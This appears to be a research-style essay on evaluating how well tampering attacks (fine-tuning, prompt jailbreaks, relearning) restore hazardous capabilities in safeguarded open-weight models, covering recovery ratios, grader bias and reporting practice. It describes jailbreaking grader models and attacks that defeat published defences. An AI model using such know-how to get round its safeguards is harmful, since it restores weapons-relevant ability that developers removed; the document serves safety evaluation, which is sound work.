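Graders need a standard of correctness to judge written answers, but few answer keys for hazardous requests are safe to publish. Evaluators therefore often build the marking scheme from answers written by a helpful-only or jailbroken model. If that model or a close relative also supplies B, the reference affects the recovery ratio twice, because its score counts as full recovery and its answers determine what counts as correct.

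### Keyword rubrics and anchor answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues graded their eight chemical weapons tasks in two ways, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference both times.

The simpler method is a keyword rubric. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the reference model's successor, wrote many answers to each task. The rubric lists technical details, such as temperatures and reagents, that appear frequently in those answers, and a tested answer earns credit for each one it contains. Because details are listed for their frequency, whether or not they are right, a tested answer earns credit for repeating Claude's consistent errors but not for including correct details that Claude rarely mentions.

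Anchored comparison is more flexible. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the tested answer with ten "anchor" answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on three or four subgoals of the task, then scores it from 0 to 8, where 4 means parity. Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that the anchors don't have to be correct, because they only provide a fixed point of comparison and a better answer can outscore them. The anchors still influence the grading somewhat, since the subgoals are steps that most of them include.

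### How well the two methods work

To test whether the methods detect errors, Kaunismaa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert realistic mistakes into Claude's answers, for example by changing a solvent or the order of the steps. They also paid chemical weapons experts to compare 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks and judge which answer in each pair would be more useful. As a baseline, they checked how often the experts preferred the longer answer.

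| Test | Keyword rubric | Comparison by Gemini | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% | not tested |
| Agreement with experts on the better answer | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with the experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The rubric beat the length rule by about four pairs out of 120, which could easily be chance. It also did worse than the length rule at predicting how strongly the experts preferred an answer. The comparison method was clearly better, but it still missed half of the mistakes, including more than a quarter of the most obvious ones.

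The 88% figure comes from the expert study, in which Gemini compared the two answers directly, without anchors. In the recovery calculation, Gemini compares each answer with the anchors instead, so the experts did not validate the exact procedure behind the published scores.

The most revealing test graded answers known to be correct. Kaunismaa and colleagues took a chemistry journal's expert-vetted articles on making harmless compounds and had a model write tasks for which the articles would be ideal answers. They then built rubrics and anchors from model answers, as before, and graded the articles as if a model had written them.

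| Source of the answer | Rubric keywords included | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.6% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1% | 2.6 |
| Expert-vetted articles | 40.4% | 4.6 |

Suppose Llama's score is S, Claude's is B, and a tampered model reproduces the articles word for word. Its recovery ratio would be 0.8/42.5, or 2%, with keyword grading and 3.8/1.8, or 211%, with anchored comparison.

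Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that this test probably exaggerates the rubrics' flaws, because the articles describe research-level chemistry and the models are likely to be much worse at that than at the hazardous tasks. A rubric built from mostly correct model answers will be mostly correct too.

### Imitation, unfamiliar answers and missed mistakes

A rubric built from the reference model can make recovery look too high or too low. In the following invented example, the rubric has 15 keywords, and experts separately judge what share of the steps in each answer would work.

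| Model | Keywords | Steps that would work | Recovery by keywords | Recovery by expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | 6 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference | 12 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Tampered model that imitates the reference | 10 | 35% | 67% | 13% |
| Tampered model that uses another valid method | 6 | 65% | 0% | 88% |

The imitator has picked up the reference's vocabulary but can rarely combine it into a working procedure. The other model has recovered most of the ability but uses reagents and temperatures that aren't on the list.

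Imitation is a particular risk when the attacker fine-tunes a model on answers from the reference model or related models, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with Llama. Their fine-tuned model closed much more of the gap to Claude when graded by keywords than when graded by anchored comparison. Copied vocabulary could explain this difference, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

Kaunismaa and colleagues ask in a conference presentation whether the gain is "just style transfer". To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on Claude's answers about other sciences, which had a similar length and format. Those models closed between 7% and 17% of the gap by anchored comparison, compared with 34% for the most closely related subject. If style had the same effect in every case, it could account for no more than about 7 points. They report this experiment only for anchored comparison, so it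 doesn't rule out a larger style effect under the keyword rubric.

When the reference is a helpful-only version of the tested model, the two will probably share vocabulary and mistakes even if neither imitates the other. If both give the same wrong temperature, both earn credit for it. The recovery ratio then measures how closely the tampered model's answers match the reference's, but not whether either model's instructions would work.

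Missed mistakes also distort the ratio when the safeguarded model refuses everything (S = 0). Suppose the tampered model should lose 60 points out of 100 for its mistakes and the reference should lose 20. The correct scores are then 40 and 80, and recovery is 50%. A grader that catches half of the mistakes gives scores of 70 and 90, which raises recovery to 78%. One that catches a tenth of them gives 94 and 98, which raises it to 96%. That grader would also pass most of the fluent but false answers that a developer can train a model to give once it has been tampered with.

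### Graders that favour their own family

The grading model can add its own bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models favoured their own answers, and the bias persisted when they ranked the answers without a rubric.

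The bias can extend to other models in the grader's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open-weight models and never let a model grade its own answers. Each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the other graders. Familiarity may partly explain this, because graders predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for that reduced the measured effect by 61%. A model from another family that was fine-tuned on Claude's answers might therefore get extra credit from a Claude grader, but the study did not include such a model.

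Graders can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. The bias was considerably worse when graders compared two answers directly, which is a reason not to use a grader from the same family as the anchors.

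Not every grader favours its own model family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen grader was harsher on its own. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports little self-preference in grading short answers taken from a given passage. Long hazardous procedures are much harder to check, so they are probably closer to the medical questions.

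In an invented example with S = 20, T = 40 and B = 60, recovery is 50%. If the grader adds five points to the reference's answers alone, recovery falls to 44%. If the tampered model also gets the five points because its writing resembles the reference's, recovery rises to 56%. If all three models get them, recovery stays at 50%. These errors matter, but they are far smaller than the difference between 2% and 211% in the journal test.

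### Checking the grader

Expert grading of a sample is the most direct check. The study by Kaunismaa and colleagues took about a week and cost $20,545.50, or roughly $171 per pair of answers. The experts judged each pair before they saw Gemini's assessment, so it couldn't influence them. If experts score answers from the safeguarded, tampered and reference models, an evaluator can also calculate a recovery ratio from their scores and compare it with the automated one.

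The sample should include answers of similar quality, because these are the hardest to grade. When Gemini repeatedly compared the same Llama and Claude answers, 76% of its points were consistent between runs, compared with 60% when both answers came from Claude. Automated grading may therefore be least reliable when a tampered model performs almost as well as its reference.

Harmless parallel tasks with known answers are cheaper and safe to publish. On the journal tasks, fine-tuning raised the ablated Llama's anchored score from 0.81 to 1.41. With Claude's 2.6 as B, recovery is about 34%, close to the 39% on the hazardous tasks. With the articles' 4.6 as B, it is only 16%. Known answers provide a ceiling that does not depend on how good the reference model is. The parallel tasks should be about as difficult as the hazardous ones, which the journal tasks probably were not.

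Answer length needs its own control. In the task where length mattered most for Llama, an extra 1,000 characters raised the anchored score by 0.14 points, about 11% of the gap to Claude. If fine-tuning had only lengthened Llama's answers from 4,000 to 8,000 characters, Claude's usual length on that task, Llama could have appeared to close 44% of the gap. To prevent this, Kaunismaa and colleagues kept answers within 1,000 characters of a 6,200-character target in nearly all their experiments.

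The grader should come from a different family than both the tested model and the reference. Gemini met this condition and caught more inserted mistakes than the other three graders tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, catching 34.3%, but it was checking altered versions of its own answers, so self-preference may have contributed to the difference. A panel of graders from several families is better still, although Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduces self-preference without eliminating it. If the recovery ratio changes substantially from one grader to another, the evaluator should report the range.

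To measure a grader's bias, the evaluator should compare how different graders score the same answers. Comparing one grader's scores for its own family with its scores for other families mixes bias with answer quality. That comparison made Qwen look like the most biased family in the study by Awuni and colleagues, largely because its answers were the best. The graders also changed their verdict 55% of the time when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in a pair, so a grader should see each pair in both orders.

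Closed models may refuse to grade hazardous text. Kaunismaa and colleagues had to jailbreak Gemini, and some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. The evaluator can check for this loss of accuracy by having the grader mark harmless answers with and without the jailbreak.

### Keeping the answer key private

Kaunismaa and colleagues published most of their grading prompts but withheld the exact tasks and rubrics because they are sensitive. Readers of studies like this can't inspect the rubrics, so they need other evidence that the grading works. An evaluator can safely disclose which models' answers were used to build the rubrics, how many inserted mistakes the grader caught, and how often it agreed with experts. Publishing a complete rubric for a harmless task, written the same way, would let outsiders look for flaws in the method.

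Evaluators should publish only total scores for the hazardous tasks. If they published answers with marks for each detail, readers could learn which parts of a weapons procedure were correct. Totals can reveal the same information if outsiders can submit unlimited answers, because someone could change one detail at a time and see whether the score rises. Whoever holds the private grading key should therefore limit submissions and round the scores. A trusted outside organisation could also regrade a sample with the key and publish only how closely its totals match the originals.

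## Choosing and reporting a reference

With the pre-safeguard checkpoint as the reference, the hypothetical model that scored 30% as released and 55% after tampering had a recovery ratio of 71%. The table keeps these two scores and changes only B. The intervals assume a 500-question test and independent errors.

| Reference | B | Recovery ratio (95% interval) | Sentence it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
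| Base model | 58% | 89% (68% to 110%) | Tampering closed most of the gap to what pretraining alone produced. |
| Helpful-only version | 60% | 83% (64% to 102%) | Tampering closed most of the gap to a version trained to comply. |
| Pre-safeguard checkpoint | 65% | 71% (56% to 87%) | Tampering undid about seven tenths of the safeguard's effect on the score. |
| The same checkpoint after a matched attack | 68% | 66% (52% to 80%) | The safeguard still cost the attacker about a third of what the same attack would otherwise have achieved. |
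| Another open model | 72% | 60% (47% to 72%) | Tampering closed three fifths of the gap to a model that anyone can download. |

All five sentences can be true of the same attack, which is a problem for any rule with a fixed cut-off. Suppose a developer considers a safeguard defeated once recovery reaches 80%. This safeguard then counts as defeated if B comes from the base model or the helpful-only version, but not if it comes from any of the others. The verdict changes at a reference score of 61.25%, less than four points below the pre-safeguard checkpoint's score. A few leftover refusals could easily lower a helpful-only version's score by that much. Sampling error also makes most of these verdicts unreliable, because only the interval for the other open model is clearly on one side of 80%.

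The same thing happens with published results. Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks, six using tampering and five using prompts, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight unlearned versions of it. The original model scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions before any attack, 71% after the best tampering attack and 75% after the best prompt attack. With 70% or 71% as B, six of the eight unlearned models exceed 80% recovery. With 75%, only three do, because recovery for RMU + LAT, RepNoise and PB&J falls to between 74% and 78%.

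The 75% figure is arguably the fairest of the three, because each unlearned model's T was also its best result from all eleven attacks. An evaluator planning a matched attack therefore has to decide in advance which attacks count towards B.

### Starting from the question

An evaluator who starts by writing down the question has much less left to choose. Most studies of tampering ask one of the following:

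- Did the safeguard remove knowledge, or only hide it?
- Did tampering make the finished model as useful for hazardous work as it would be without the safeguard?
- Does releasing the model add to what attackers can already do?

The table matches each question and safeguard to a reference. The control is an extra test for another likely explanation of the result.

| Question | Safeguard | First choice | Fallback | Control |
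|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed? | Refusal training | Pre-safeguard checkpoint, with likelihood scoring | Base model, scored the same way | The same comparison on a harmless subject |
| Knowledge removed? | Unlearning | Pre-safeguard checkpoint after a matched attack | Base model after a matched attack | The same attack on a model that never learned the material |
| Knowledge kept out? | Data filtering | Unfiltered counterpart after a matched attack | A smaller filtered and unfiltered pair | Fine-tuning the filtered model on unrelated text |
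| Usefulness restored? | Refusal training | Developer's helpful-only version | A copy with its refusals removed by a different method from the attack under test | Harmless written tasks, compared with the released model |
| Usefulness restored? | Unlearning | Helpful-only version that never went through unlearning | Base model with harmless instruction training | Harmless written tasks in a neighbouring subject |
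| Usefulness restored? | Data filtering | Unfiltered counterpart with the same later training and no refusals | Several similar models trained on unfiltered data, with their refusals removed | The same test with relevant documents in the prompt |
| Danger added? | Any | Most capable model already available, after an attack of similar strength | That model's published scores | A fixed standard of danger |

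For refusal training, S and B will usually be almost equal on a knowledge test. The evaluator should then report no gap and leave out the recovery ratio.

In an unlearning example from the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), an attack on the model's activations raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Because T and B are so close, recovery is about 100% for any S well below them. Using the original model after a matched attack as the reference could still lower that figure.

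Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart, both with and without the relevant documents, separates missing knowledge from missing skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information in the prompt. If a filtered model that has been tampered with matches its unfiltered counterpart only when both have the documents, it probably lacks the facts but can apply them. An attacker who already has the documents would then gain little from using the unfiltered model instead. Finding the right documents is a separate skill. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no direct test of whether large models without knowledge of a subject are worse at finding documents about it.

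Some models, such as gpt-oss, have both filtered training data and refusal training. To measure the filter's effect on written answers, an evaluator would need an unfiltered counterpart and have to remove refusals from both models in the same way. If the counterpart still refused, B would be too low and the filter would appear to have had little effect.

Using a fallback reference changes what the result means, so the evaluator should say which reference was unavailable and whether the fallback probably raises or lowers the result.

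### Fixing the reference in advance

Someone who wants a safeguard to look strong benefits from a high-scoring reference, and a critic benefits from a low-scoring one.

The evaluator should choose the main reference before seeing T, but this may not be enough, because many candidates have public scores and anyone can tell from those scores alone which reference would produce the lowest ratio. It is safer to choose by how a model was made, using a rule such as "the latest checkpoint before unlearning".

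The written plan should also include the fallback, the test version, how refusals are handled, the effort allowed for each attack, and the smallest gap between S and B that permits a ratio. If several helpful-only versions exist and the evaluator intends to use the highest-scoring one, the plan should include that rule.

Some references will fail their checks, for example because a helpful-only model refuses a fifth of the requests or because B is too close to S. The evaluator can then switch to the planned fallback, because neither reason depends on how well the attack worked. A reference that someone proposes after seeing T can still be informative, but the report should label it as a later addition.

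### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the result with a different reference. This requires:

- **All raw scores.** These are S, T and every B, with the number of questions and the version of the test. For a public test such as WMDP, each model's result on every question should be available as well, so that others can calculate paired intervals.
- **How each reference was made and checked.** The report should identify the exact checkpoint, describe any training that separates it from the released model, and give its compliance rate and its scores on harmless tasks.
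- **The attack effort on each model.** This includes the methods, the amount of data, the number of settings tried, the computing time and the rule for choosing the best run.
- **Compliance and accuracy separately.** For written answers, the report should also say how the evaluator checked the grader.
- **Intervals, and what they cover.** The report should say whether they include differences between repeated attacks.
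- **Results under at least two references.** One should be the main reference from the plan.

For the hypothetical model, the main result could read: "Tampering raised the score from 30% to 55%. The pre-safeguard checkpoint scored 65% before the same attack and 68% after it. Recovery was 66% (52% to 80%) relative to the attacked checkpoint and 71% (56% to 87%) relative to the untouched one."

Attack effort needs this much detail because it can decide the outcome. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a weak fine-tuning attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data. The model scored 0.07 out of 1 for harmful answers after that attack, but at least 0.82 after the full-strength version. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods in its comparison could prevent relearning once attackers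 searched a wide enough range of learning rates.

A count of training steps doesn't show whether an attack is practical. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The report should therefore also give the time, the cost, and how hard it would be to obtain the training data.

### What current test suites report

Researchers have begun to build standard sets of attacks and tests. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) ranks eleven models by how well they withstand fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench and Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit cover other attacks and measures. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presents a new safeguard instead of a test suite, but it also reports tamper resistance differently.

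| Source | Main result | Compared with | Attack settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Safety multiplied by general ability, over the whole attack | Other models in the ranking | The same for every model |
| Hossain and colleagues | Harmfulness of answers after tampering | For defended models, the undefended model after the same attacks | 40 trials for each model and attack |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Compliance, accuracy and their product | The same model before tampering | Automatic tuning available |
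| Glarou and Jaggi | Amount of fine-tuning needed to reach a target | An unfiltered model that nobody has attacked | Best learning rate and schedule for each model |

None of the four reports a share of capability recovered, and only Glarou and Jaggi define full recovery.

Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it every 100. They define safety as the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, multiply that share by average accuracy on three general tests, and combine the products over the whole run. Testing throughout the attack is an advantage because a safeguard that fails at step 400 is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end with the same score.

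Without a reference, however, the index can't separate the effect of a safeguard from a lack of knowledge. An undefended model that gets the same share a of biology and general questions right has an index of a(1 − a), which is highest when a is 50%. A model at 50% scores 0.25 and a more capable one at 80% scores 0.16, although neither has a safeguard. This may partly explain why two small models without special tamper defences, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, top the ranking.

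The index can also score a broken model as safe. The TAR model has an average safety of 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. Its low general ability still puts it last in the ranking, but the safety figure alone would mislead a reader.

Dahlgren and Muhamed say that a Llama 3 8B model defended with LAT outperforms the undefended baseline, with an index of 0.321 against 0.316, but the baseline is Llama 3.1 8B, a different model. The 0.005 difference is also tiny for a test with 100 biology questions. A biology score near 50% would have a standard error of five points, which changes the index by about 0.03 if general accuracy is 60%. Since they already measure scores throughout the attack, they could get a recovery ratio for every checkpoint by running the original Llama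 3 8B through the same process.

Hossain and colleagues come closer to a matched attack. They search for the best attack settings for each model separately, and compare five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the original. After malicious attacks, the CRL version had an average harmfulness score of 0.85, the same as the original. This is good evidence, without needing a ratio, that the defence failed. But the score measures how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so it can't show whether hazardous knowledge came back.

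Their 10% limit on lost ability uses each model's general knowledge score before the attack as its reference. The TAR version scored about 18% before any attack and the original scored about 45%, so an attacked TAR model had to stay above only 16%, while the attacked original had to stay above 40%. An evaluator could report both models against the original's pre-attack score to show this difference.

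### Measuring the cost of recovery

Glarou and Jaggi fix the level of recovery and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to reach it. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Their target was an unfiltered model's loss (its average prediction error) on medical papers from PubMed. The table gives the average of three attack runs for each of the largest models.

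| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering of individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, with training against medical text during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The number of tokens an attack needs to reach the reference's loss is easier to interpret than a percentage, and it avoids the absurd ratios that a small gap between S and B can produce. It still depends on the reference, because a stronger unfiltered model would set a lower target loss, which the attack would need more tokens to reach.

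The result also depends heavily on what counts as recovery. The document filter removed roughly four billion tokens of mostly medical text, yet training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, was enough to bring the loss back to the unfiltered model's level. The model can hardly have learned all the missing medicine from so little text, so it probably lowered its loss partly by adapting to the style of the papers. After the longer attack, the model trained against medical text scored about the same on medical questions as the token-filtered model, although it had needed nine times as many tokens to reach the PubMed target.

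Matched tuning effort is as important for comparing the amount of training required as for comparing scores. In the rescaling experiment by Rosati and colleagues, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model took a median of 125 steps to answer 60% of its training questions correctly without rescaling, and the filtered model took 150. With rescaling, the unfiltered model took 225 steps and the filtered model took 125.

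The two kinds of result complement each other. An evaluator can report both the recovery after a fixed budget and the budget needed to reach the reference score. If no attack reached that score within the fixed budget, the evaluator can report that in place of the second result.

### Should everyone use the same reference?

A common reference would make results easier to compare and leave less room for choosing a reference that makes them look favourable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most downloaded model family from each of ten organisations, all released in 2025, and found tampering tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from independent testing is several hundred steps. They also warn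 that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that only do well in evaluations.

Using one public model to supply B in every study would be the simplest standard, but it could rank safeguards in the wrong order. Suppose the standard model scores 72%, and models X and Y, which originally scored 50% and 80%, both score 30% with their safeguards. Tampering raises X to 50%, for a recovery ratio of 48%, and Y to 60%, for a ratio of 71%. X's safeguard looks better because its ratio is lower, even though it failed completely and Y's still suppresses 20 points.

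Using each model's own base version avoids that problem, but the bias varies between model families. Hossain and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models usually scored higher than their base models. Comparing models with their base versions would therefore make tampering look less successful for Qwen3 and more successful for Llama 3, so no single correction would work for both families.

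The best general standard is probably the closest version of the model without the safeguard, after a matched attack. But it doesn't measure added danger, and developers would have some control over the result. For example, a developer could give its unprotected checkpoint extra biology training, which would raise B and make recovery look lower.

Standardising which scores evaluators report therefore seems better than insisting on one ratio. Every study could report S, T, the closest unprotected version's scores before and after a matched attack, and the score of one agreed public model. The public model would mainly be a check on the test conditions. If two laboratories got 72% and 64% for the same public model on the same questions, readers would know that differences in prompts or scoring could also explain an eight-point difference between their tampered models.

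A developer that considers its unprotected checkpoint too dangerous to publish can still let an outside evaluator test and attack it on the developer's machines. The evaluator could then publish the scores and confirm how the developer made the checkpoint, without anyone else getting the weights.
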